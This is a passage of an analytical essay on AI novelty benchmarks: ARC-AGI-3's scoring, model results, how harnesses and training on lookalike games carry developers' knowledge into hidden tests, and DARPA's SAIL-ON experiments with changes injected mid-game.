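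The private games are also harder, which makes the difference between public and private scores hard to interpret. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 13.33% on the public set and 7.78% on the semi-private set. Unfamiliar mechanics could explain the drop, but so could the greater difficulty alone.

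The official leaderboard leaves out public-set scores. To show how little these scores mean, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves.

Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the benchmark. To check this, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions joined end to end. If it could, the games were probably too alike.

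Suppose a program that solves game A has 400 lines and one that solves game B has 600, for a total of 1,000. If a single 450-line program solves both games, it is 55% shorter than the two programs combined, and the pair fails the check. If the shortest joint program has 700 lines, it is only 30% shorter and the pair passes, even though the games share about 300 lines' worth of structure.

This check is lenient. The 450-line program also solves game B, so the 600-line program for B was longer than necessary. If both separate programs were as short as possible, no joint program could be shorter than the longer of the two. The pair could then fail only if both separate programs had the same length and one program of that length solved both games. Real programs are rarely that short, so the check can still detect two games that one general method solves, but it will pass many pairs that share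 much of their mechanics.

The check is a rough version of the dissimilarity functions that Boult and colleagues described, with program length as the measure. It compares the games only with each other, so it doesn't measure how different a game is from everything in a model's training data.

### What "humans score 100%" means

The Foundation tested candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, where 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 games. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they solved. They got no instructions and had one attempt at each game, though they could restart a level. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only the games in which at least two people completed every level. They revised or dropped the rest.

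The launch announcement's statement that "Humans score 100%" doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that all ten people who tried the public game r11l solved it, but only two of the 12 who tried sp80, also public, did. Across all 25 public games, which are easier than the rest, players completely solved the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%.

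The human score is 100% partly because the designers removed any game that people could not solve. The score shows that untrained people can work out each game without help, so a machine's failure can't be blamed on an impossible task. It doesn't show what an average person would score on the whole test.

### Counting actions

A system can sometimes win a game by trying many actions, without understanding the game. The Foundation ran a preview competition in the summer of 2025 with three hidden games. The winning program, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and explored as widely as it could to improve its chances of finding a winning combination. It scored 12.58%.

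The official score therefore depends on how many actions a system takes as well as on whether it finishes. Only actions that affect the game count. A system can reason for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score. For each level the formula is

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system took. (The equation printed in the paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.) Squaring makes inefficiency expensive. A system that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for the level.

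In April 2026, the Foundation changed h from the second-best human player's result to the median for players who completed the level, and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. It had found that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could lock a player out of the best route, so a baseline set by an unusually efficient player rewarded luck. It also found that under the old cap, someone could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100% overall.

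Suppose five people complete a level in 16, 20, 24, 30 and 50 actions, and an AI system takes 30. Under the launch rules h is 20, and the system scores (20/30)² = 44%. Under the revised rules h is 24, and it scores (24/30)² = 64%. If the system took 20 actions instead, it would score 100% under the launch rules and 115% under the revised rules, where the formula gives (24/20)² = 144% but scores are capped at 115%.

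Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the levels have weights from 1 to 6, which add up to 21. A system that matches the human baseline on the first level, a tutorial, and completes no others scores 1/21, or 4.8%, for that game. If it matches the baseline on the first three levels, it scores 6/21, or 29%. A bonus for efficiency can make up for a weak level, but it can't raise a game's score above the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games. An overall score of 0.5% could come from a system that completes the tutorial efficiently in about one game in ten and completes no other levels.

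In Chollet's terms, the number of actions stands for the experience gained inside the game, so the score leaves out the experience that went into training the model.

### Scores since the launch

At launch, every model the Foundation tested scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April version of the technical paper, which used the revised formula, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20% even though the new formula is more generous, so something other than the formula must also have changed. Differences this small probably don't show which model was better.

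The most comparable later scores come from what the Foundation calls its *Standard harness*. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and tools during a test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the Standard version as carrying forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Successive best scores on the semi-private games were:

| Model | Date | Score |
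|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, rescored in April | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Before July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both below the best score at the benchmark's launch. The record then rose from 1.5% for Opus 4.8 to 62.7% for Astra in September.

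The test conditions were not fully constant. When the Foundation tested Opus 4.8, it also changed the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI objected that the Standard harness discards its models' reasoning after each action. Astra's Standard scores also ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers requested.

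Chance in the choice of games is a smaller worry. If the 55 semi-private games were a random sample of possible games, the standard error of a 62.7% average would be at most about 6.5 percentage points. The jumps from 7.78% to 30.16% and then to 62.7% are much larger.

ARC Prize's results page lists still higher scores after September: 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. These scores can't simply be added to the series above, because the page doesn't name the harness behind each one. Its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches Astra's result in a different harness, the *Provider Adapter*, which preserves a model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

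The same page lists two models with similar scores on the older puzzles but very different scores on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 83.9% and 81.7% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. Different harnesses might account for part of this gap, but success on one kind of hidden task is evidently weak evidence of success on another.

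### How Astra played

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote itself compact notes during the games, in a shorthand it made up as it played. In the game s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms that extend and retract, it recorded each mechanism's length, the coordinates of the controls that changed it, and the order in which to make the changes. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another game, wa30, it noted the turn number, the player's position, whether the player was carrying anything and which way the player faced.

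Other models had done something similar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated tasks into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections. But ARC Prize thought Astra's notes stood out for their precision and density.

Notes like these suggest that Astra was building a model of each game's rules and planning with it. However, evidence about games its developers could not have seen comes from the semi-private scores, not from these notes, because s5i5 and wa30 are both in the public set, which had been available for months before Astra's release.

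Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. The Foundation found that once a leading model has worked out the mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, the Foundation had expected even a successful AI system to need much more exploration than a person.

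Astra took fewer actions, but its semi-private run at that setting cost $17,332, or about $315 a game. The Foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Part of Astra's advantage may come from reasoning at length before each move, which the score does not measure.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way. It then added programs for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize warned that the human players had no such tools, so these results reflect the model and its tools together.

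### What a success can show

If a game stayed secret, no developer could have written its solution into the system, and the system could not have memorised it. A system that completes the game must have worked out at least some of the rules while playing. Completing such a game is much better evidence of developer-aware generalisation than a good score on an ordinary held-out test.

But although each hidden game is new to developers, the format has been public since the preview in July 2025, more than a year before Astra's release. The technical paper describes the games as full of "unknown unknowns", which is fair from the player's side, since the player isn't told the rules or the goal. But a developer who has played the public games knows that the hidden ones will have a grid of coloured cells, a few possible actions, some arrangement that counts as a win, and later levels that build on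 earlier ones. The developer could prepare a system for all of that, much as Google's engineers prepared for strange objects without foreseeing the duck. A score doesn't show how much a system worked out in the game and how much it owed to skills acquired by practising on similar games.

Soon after the launch, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Scores rose rapidly within six months. ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra was AGI. It pointed out that the test has a narrow scope and format, and that its games, unlike the real world, are deterministic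 and closed-ended.

In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so a player who has seen a wall block the square once can rely on it. Road users are less predictable, and a driver can't assume that the next cyclist will stop at a junction because the last one did. A closed-ended game also has a winning condition that its designers wrote down and at least two people found, whereas on a road there may be no good solution, and the car can't undo a move or start over.

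The ARC-AGI-3 games also don't test whether a system notices that something is new. The player can tell from the first frame that it doesn't know the rules, so it can start experimenting at once. Google's car had to recognise in the middle of an ordinary drive that the scene ahead was unusual. A system could do very well on the games and still carry on as usual when a familiar street changed in a way that mattered.

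The Foundation is considering how its next tests might evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, already use the name ARC-AGI-4 for a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test would drop the fixed winning condition, so its examiners would need another way to judge answers nobody had foreseen.

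## How developers' knowledge gets into a hidden test

A developer who knows the format of a hidden test can train a system on a huge number of similar tasks, or write software that guides it through them. Part of a good score then comes from the developer's preparation, even though the answers stay secret.

### Training on lookalikes

*ARC-AGI-3*, a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a simple way for developers to prepare a model for the older coloured-grid puzzles. The developer asks the model to invent and solve similar puzzles, and a program checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions and repeats the process with the improved model. According to the paper, this can scale to millions of puzzles.

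After enough rounds, most hidden puzzles will resemble something in the training data, so the system has little left to work out during the test. The developer has anticipated many of the hidden puzzles without seeing them, simply by training the system on so many others, much as the tic-tac-toe programmer anticipated boards she never looked at. This works only if the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, and the Foundation believes they were in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

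The Foundation's evidence comes from its testing of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and the Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. But the colour code used in ARC puzzles does assign green to 3 and magenta to 6.

Gemini's training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles, or writing about them, and the model recognised the format from the digits alone. Luck is a poor explanation, because even with the right ten colours, a model that matched them to the ten digits at random would get both 3 and 6 right only once in 90 tries. The code also doesn't look like a common convention, since the usual numbering of terminal colours makes 3 yellow and 6 cyan.

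That is only weak evidence that Google ran the training loop. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, and a model could have learned the colour code from other people's programs and discussions. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help much with solving a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* leaves open whether the exposure was accidental or intentional, and says the Foundation can't tell how much it raised scores. A better test would give models the same puzzles in an unfamiliar encoding, for example with arbitrary symbols instead of digits. A large drop in the score would suggest that the models had relied on practice with the format, though the new symbols might just be harder to read.

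NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, openly used a lot of synthetic data. Its system then trained further on each puzzle's examples during the test. The score therefore reflects both advance preparation and learning on the spot, and it can't be used alone to work out how much each contributed.

ARC-AGI-3's private games are deliberately different from its public ones. This makes the loop less effective but doesn't prevent it, because a developer can invent games with mechanics that no public game has. The developer also doesn't need to build a separate checker, because the game software reports when a player completes a level.

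### Putting the knowledge into the harness

A developer can also improve the harness around the model without changing the model itself. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* that if an engineer has to study the failures and redesign the harness for every new task, the improvement is in "the engineer's understanding, transferred into the system by hand", not in the system's own ability to adapt.

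Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then ran the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers could not access at the time. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one called Duke. On the game bp35, it scored 0% with or without Duke. The Foundation concluded that a harness's performance on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones.

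These two results are weaker support for that conclusion than they appear. The Decoder described the 97.1% as a score on a known game and the 0% as a score on an unfamiliar one, but neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games the paper lists. If the list is complete, the researchers had seen neither game, and their work carried over to one and failed on the other. The results do support the Foundation's other conclusion, that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and send commands well enough to win. They also show that a harness can take a model from total failure to near-perfect play on one game and not help at all on another.

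Lehmann and Vahdati ran a larger experiment on transfer, in which the models built the harnesses themselves. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort each built three harnesses, for a total of 27. Each model played five development games through its harness, received the records and revised the code twice. Another 20 public games were held out, and the models got no feedback from them.

Before any revision, the harnesses scored about the same on both groups of games, 26.1 on the development games and 24.5 on the held-out games. Two revisions raised the development score by 8.4 points but the held-out score by only 2.8, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4, so the true average gain on held-out games could be zero. Fifteen harnesses improved on the held-out games and twelve got worse, but many of these individual changes mean little, since ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard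 deviation of 4 points. The gap between the two gains was 5.6 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 9.8, so tuning on known games inflated the score on those games even though no human was involved.

### Should the leaderboard exclude harnesses?

The Foundation's official leaderboard is meant only for systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. According to the paper, this is because the test should measure the general intelligence of AI models, not how much human intelligence went into a system built for the test. The paper compares an unprepared model to a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about the games.

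The rule targets two kinds of preparation:

- *Task-specific overfitting* uses knowledge of particular public games, in a system that is then tested on those same games.
- *Domain-specific overfitting* uses knowledge of what ARC-AGI-3 games are like in general. A developer might train a model on synthetic lookalikes or write suitable strategies into a harness.

Results from specially built harnesses go on a separate community leaderboard, where teams report their own scores and the Foundation doesn't normally check them.

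People disagreed almost immediately about which harnesses were tailored to the benchmark. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News thread about a harness from the company Symbolica, the user lairv relayed Symbolica's claim that the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

One objection to the rule is that there is no need to ban harnesses full of tricks for the public games, because they will do badly on the hidden ones. The Foundation's own competition, which uses hidden games, provides some support for this. ARC Prize (2026), announcing the first milestone prizes, reported that the winning team, Tufa Labs, kept its harness generic and found that hand-crafted tools made its model play worse. The third-placed entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

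I think the objection is right about task-specific overfitting and wrong about the domain-specific kind.

 

Suppose a developer writes into a harness, "Press each key once and note what moves. Look for a small picture of the goal near the edge." The advice names no particular game, so it could raise the system's score on the hidden games as much as on the public ones. The system would then do better on games its developer had never seen because the developer had told it how such games tend to work.

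Another objection is that tools and memory are part of any system that people use. *Schema* (2026) reports that a harness in which the model writes the game's rules as an executable program raised scores on the public games from 1.2–20.2% to 86.1–99.2%. The paper concludes that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use their knowledge.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar case for a harness that it says developers already use in ordinary products. It compares its score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 to the model's official 30.16%. But the official score comes from the 55 semi-private games, while the Strands run covered 25 games, the same number as in the easier public set. The setup was also less general than "production" suggests, because it saved the board and a log of moves to files, an approach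 taken from PRO-LONG, which researchers had built around ARC-AGI-3 games.

Whether to count the tools depends on the claim. A company buying an AI system cares what the model and harness can do together, but anyone claiming that a system handles things its developers didn't anticipate has to separate out what the developers supplied. The official rule does this only partly. It excludes visible harnesses, but according to the paper, a model may be using its own tools behind the provider's interface, where outsiders can't see them. Training is just as hard to see, so the Foundation might list a model as unprepared even if its provider had trained it on a million lookalike games.

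### Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%

The hardest harnesses to classify contain nothing about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

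OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. One retains the reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games when the model came out in September. Its best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, which has both features. Those two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. When both harnesses used maximum effort, the gap was nearly as large, with scores of 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning effort set to "none", the gap was larger, with scores of 35.2% and 96.7%.

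TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

The extra points seem to reflect little of the developers' knowledge of the task, because the features contain no rules, goals or strategies for grid games. In Chollet's terms, having the features would barely shorten the program needed to win any particular game. They mostly preserve what the model itself has inferred while playing.

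Losing that information can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, gave a small model, GPT-6 Luna, a fact early in an episode and later asked it to choose that fact from ten options. With the full history available, it was right in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped the older turns, it was still right every time if it could look the fact up again, but only 7.5% of the time if it couldn't. A model that forgets a game's rules can often rediscover them by experimenting, but the extra actions lower its score.

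Lencevicius also took apart the gap between the two ARC harnesses by changing one component at a time. He used Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games:

| What the harness did | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Dropped old turns and invited the model to take notes (close to Standard) | 9.2 |
| Summarised old turns and invited notes | 63.1 |
| Summarised old turns without inviting notes | 36.3 |
| Summarised old turns and kept the model's reasoning, without inviting notes (Provider Adapter) | 71.8 |

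Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap by itself. One sentence inviting the model to take notes seems to have added 27 points, or 13 if an earlier run of one game replaces its rerun. The evidence is thin because each combination of game and harness had only one counted run, Lencevicius selected games with a large known gap, and two runs of one game under the same settings scored 58 and 18. Still, the results fit OpenAI's explanation that lost memory caused much of the problem.

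General context management does reflect a prior, since its developers expected long tasks in which early discoveries would matter later. But that expectation applies equally to writing software or planning a trip, and it reflects very little knowledge of ARC-AGI-3. On this reading, the 99.9% is fair evidence about Astra as a complete system, and the 62.7% measures how well the model performs when it has to choose what to write down.

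OpenAI identified the value of these settings by studying failures on ARC-AGI-3 itself. Picking the general settings that do best on a test brings in a little knowledge of that test. The effect is probably small here because the settings were already in OpenAI's products. A bigger uncertainty is whether Astra had trained on similar games, which could have raised both scores.

### New puzzles from familiar parts

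Hidden tasks can also be new as a whole but made of familiar pieces. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to test whether practice on some rules helps a system with others. Public puzzle generators produce all 400 ARC-AGI-1 training rules from a library of 160 basic functions. Lenton and colleagues infer that their held-out puzzles share these functions. That is plausible, but the held-out puzzles come from a separate evaluation set, which the generators don't cover.

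Shared parts still leave a lot of room for novelty. With 160 functions, there are 25,600 ordered pairs and about 4.1 million ordered triples, although many of these would not make sensible puzzles. A training loop that generates millions of puzzles could cover the short combinations well, but its coverage would fall rapidly as the combinations got longer.

In the experiment, a system worked through 200 different puzzles based on 25 rules. Each example it requested and each wrong answer used one unit of a 16-unit budget, and a failure counted as using all 16. The experimenters then froze the system and gave it two tests. The seen test had new puzzles based on the same 25 rules, and the held-out test had puzzles based on 100 rules that the system had not met during practice.

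The score is the fraction by which practice reduced the system's spending, compared with wiping its memory before every puzzle. If the system spent 10 units per puzzle with its memory wiped and 6 with practice, the score would be 0.4.

| System and what it kept from practice | Seen rules | Held-out rules |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, stored examples | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, a stored program for each rule | 0.81 | 0.05 |
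| GLM-5.3 Flash, notes and programs kept with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, further training of the model itself | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The first three held-out savings are statistically indistinguishable from zero. A program for one rule can't be expected to solve another, but the systems could have stored reusable parts, which might have helped. Only further training, in which Qwen learned to imitate GLM, produced a clear benefit on held-out rules.

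Some of that benefit came from learning to use the harness. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 held-out puzzles in the harness and 31 in a simpler setup without it. After training, it solved 47 to 52, so it probably also got better at the puzzles themselves.

Lenton and colleagues call the saving on held-out puzzles a measure of generalisation, but it only measures generalisation to puzzles that weren't in the practice set. The held-out puzzles had been public for years, and the models could have been trained on them earlier, so the saving doesn't measure how the models handle puzzles that are new to their developers.

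To verify other people's systems, Lenton and colleagues keep a private set of 50 new rules, half for practice and half for the held-out test. Entrants can't have seen these rules, so the test comes closer to giving systems situations their developers did not anticipate. But agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rules, which may therefore resemble puzzles that other developers' models would generate for training.

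### A checklist for reported results

These questions help in deciding whether a result shows that a system handled developer-relative novelty:

- **Who could have seen the tasks?** They should have been hidden from the developers of both the model and the harness until both were finished. Scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games fail this condition for anyone who built a system after their release.
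- **Could developers have generated close substitutes?** If they could produce and check similar tasks in bulk, secrecy alone is weak evidence, and it matters what the model trained on.
- **What does the harness contain?** Instructions about grids, goals or likely rules are knowledge of the task. A memory feature that works the same way in unrelated jobs mostly isn't.
- **How did the developers choose the settings?** Trying many versions and reporting the best one can fit a system to a test even if every version is general.
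- **Does the comparison change only one thing?** Two models should run in the same harness and on the same set of tasks, with enough repeated runs to rule out luck.
- **How well would the system do without learning during the test?** If it scores just as well with its memory wiped between attempts, the success probably came from what it already knew.

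## Experiments that change the rules midway

Between 2019 and 2023, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, ran a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). It tested whether AI systems notice when something familiar changes, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't do. Teams built AI agents for familiar games and tasks. Partway through a run, outside evaluators changed something without telling the agent or its builders what had changed. Such a change is called an *injected novelty*.

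### How a trial worked

The main rule of DARPA's SAIL-ON program was a firewall between the people who built agents and the people who evaluated them. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introduction to open-world AI* that in earlier research the same people had often designed and tested an agent, so the changes weren't truly unanticipated. DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them. The evaluators wrote programs that could generate changes in Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom and CartPole, and in image and activity recognition. By the end, every agent had to cope with changes in three of these domains and in a military simulation.

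An agent first trained on the ordinary version of its task. Each trial began with more ordinary games, then the evaluators made a change at a point unknown to the agent and left it in place. They repeated the trial many times, making the change at different points. For comparison, they ran the same trials with a *baseline agent*, a strong conventional player that had no way to notice or adapt to changes.

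The evaluators scored agents on detecting the change and on performing well after it. In the final phase, they also asked agents to say what kind of change it was.

A trial counted as a correct detection only if the agent raised no alarm before the change and at least one after it. This condition is strict. If an agent has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each ordinary game and the change comes after 50 games, its chance of reaching the change without a false alarm is only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so it fails about 40% of such trials before the change occurs.

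Two ratios measured performance:

- Novelty reaction performance (NRP) = the agent's performance after the change / the baseline agent's performance before it
- Performance task improvement (PTI) = the agent's performance after the change / (the agent's + the baseline agent's performance after the change)

If the baseline agent wins 60% of games before the change and 20% after it, and the new agent wins 50% after it, NRP is 50/60 = 0.83 and PTI is 50/70 = 0.71. A PTI of 0.5 would mean the new agent did no better than the baseline. The evaluators also calculated PTI separately for the first and last tenth of the games after the change, which distinguishes a quick recovery from a slow one.

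Neither ratio shows how the agent got its result. An agent can score well without adapting if its method never depended on what changed, as with the CartPole controller that kept its pole up under altered gravity. Holder and colleagues call such agents robust, and the programme found some.

### Eight kinds of change

A working group in the programme sorted changes by the part of the world they affect. The chess examples in the table come from Holder and colleagues, and the others come from *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), a test built on a copy of Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs.

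| Level | Chess | Angry Birds |
|---|---|---|
| **Objects** (things without goals) | The board has more columns | A pig or block has a new colour |
| **Agents** (things with goals) | The opponent uses a new opening | A fan appears and blows objects sideways |
| **Actions** (how other agents behave) | The opponent takes longer over each move | An existing updraught blows harder |
| **Relations** (how things are arranged) | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | The slingshot stands on the right, not the left |
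| **Interactions** (how things affect each other) | Capturing a piece also costs the player one | Round wooden blocks become magnetic |
| **Rules or environment** | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square | Gravity pulls upwards |
| **Goals** (what other agents aim at) | A win requires capturing one piece of each type | The updraught becomes a downdraught |
| **Events** (changes that no agent causes directly) | Captured pieces return after a delay | A storm starts once the first bird is dead |

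In the military version, a simulated fighter jet had to destroy an ammunition store while evading two missile launchers. Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) report in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* that when the missiles' range increased, the AI agent controlling the jet did not recognise the change. It kept sending aircraft, and the launchers kept shooting them down. They add that the eight levels may not cover every possible novelty, that some changes fit more than one level, and that a higher level is not necessarily harder to handle.

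Evaluators also made easy, medium and hard versions of each change. For the missiles, these could be ranges of 50, 55 and 60 km. Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* that the labels refer to how hard it is to keep performing after the change, not how hard the change is to notice. But the programme found no clear way to measure difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends so much on the agent.

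### A hundred games of Monopoly

Such labels can fit the Monopoly evaluation badly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that played trials of 100 games, each against three copies of a simple baseline player. The evaluators made one change during one of the 100 games and kept it for the rest.

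The agent looked only one move ahead, because dice, cards and opponents make longer plans unreliable. It chose the move that led to the most valuable position, adding up the mortgage value of its property, the rent it expected to gain or lose over the next five turns and the next five laps of the board, and the benefit of completing a colour set. It calculated these values from the current board, so if a rent changed, it used the new rent in the same formula. It also tracked the number of dice, their sides and how often each number came up.

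This early evaluation used three types of change instead of the eight levels:

- Class novelties (CN) are new kinds of thing, such as a new class of property or a new action.
- Attribute novelties (AN) are new values for familiar things, such as a different rent or mortgage rate.
- Representation novelties (RN) are rearrangements, such as properties in different positions or colour sets.

The "detected" columns below give *novelty detection accuracy* (NDA), the percentage of trials in which the agent spotted the change without an earlier false alarm. The win rate with no change is the *pre-novelty win percentage* (PNWP). The rival figures are the best results from any competing team on each measure.

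| Change | Detected (%) | Best rival (%) | Games won (%) | Best rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| CN, easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| CN, medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| CN, hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| AN, easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| AN, medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| AN, hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| RN, easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
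| RN, medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| RN, hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

The agent's advantage over the baseline players almost disappeared on the hard class novelties, where its win rate was close to the 25% expected of four equally good players. It detected these changes twice as often as any rival did, but won far fewer games than the best rival. On the hard representation novelties, the agent either missed the change or gave a false alarm before it in about two-thirds of trials, but its overall win rate was higher than with no change.

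The agent's design explains part of this. The agent could use a new rent or board position correctly without ever declaring that the game had changed. But the formula may have no place for a new class of property or action, even if the agent notices it. The agent's win rate also depends on its opponents, and rises when a change hurts the three simple players more than it hurts the agent. That might be how the agent reached 94.4% on medium attribute novelties, but the builders could not check because the evaluators kept the actual changes secret.

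Small differences in the detection columns mean little. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but 90.3% matches 28 out of 31 and 3.3% matches 1 out of 30, which suggests about 30 trials. With that many, a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The fall in games won from 76.5% to 28.9% is probably too large to be due to chance, since each trial contains many games.

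SAIL-ON later ran three major evaluations, each with more kinds of change and more domains than the one before. In their overview, Holder and colleagues report lessons rather than final scores or a complete review of the results. One lesson, which matches the Monopoly table, is that performance after a change does not depend directly on detecting it accurately. An agent may lose games while it looks for changes, so builders had to decide how much looking was worthwhile. Teams also developed methods for characterisation, which means identifying the kind of change that had occurred, but this did not significantly help agents adapt.

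### Upside-down gravity and the wrong key

Gamage and colleagues wanted to prevent agents from succeeding only because a change didn't affect them. They combined the eight Angry Birds changes with five kinds of physical problem, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig, and designed each of the 40 combinations so that the old solution would not work. Eleven agents and 47 volunteers took the test.

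The table shows the pass rate over the second half of the tasks that followed each change. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that learns from rewards how good each possible shot is. One version stopped learning before the change, and the other had an extra component for adapting to new situations.

| Change | People | DQN, adapting | DQN, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95 | 79 | 65 |
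| Agents | 85 | 73 | 6 |
| Actions | 78 | 56 | 7 |
| Relations | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Interactions | 69 | 75 | 10 |
| Environment | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| Goals | 78 | 45 | 7 |
| Events | 76 | 21 | 27 |

Averaged over the eight changes, people passed 84% of these tasks and the adapting DQN passed 44%, even though the DQN had 40 tasks in which to adapt and people had four. The experimenters also told the DQN, but not the people, when the change arrived. The DQN beat people on only one change, magnetic blocks, and only with the extra practice. People had years of experience with wind, magnets and storms, but none of them had lived with upward gravity, and they still passed 92% of those tasks.

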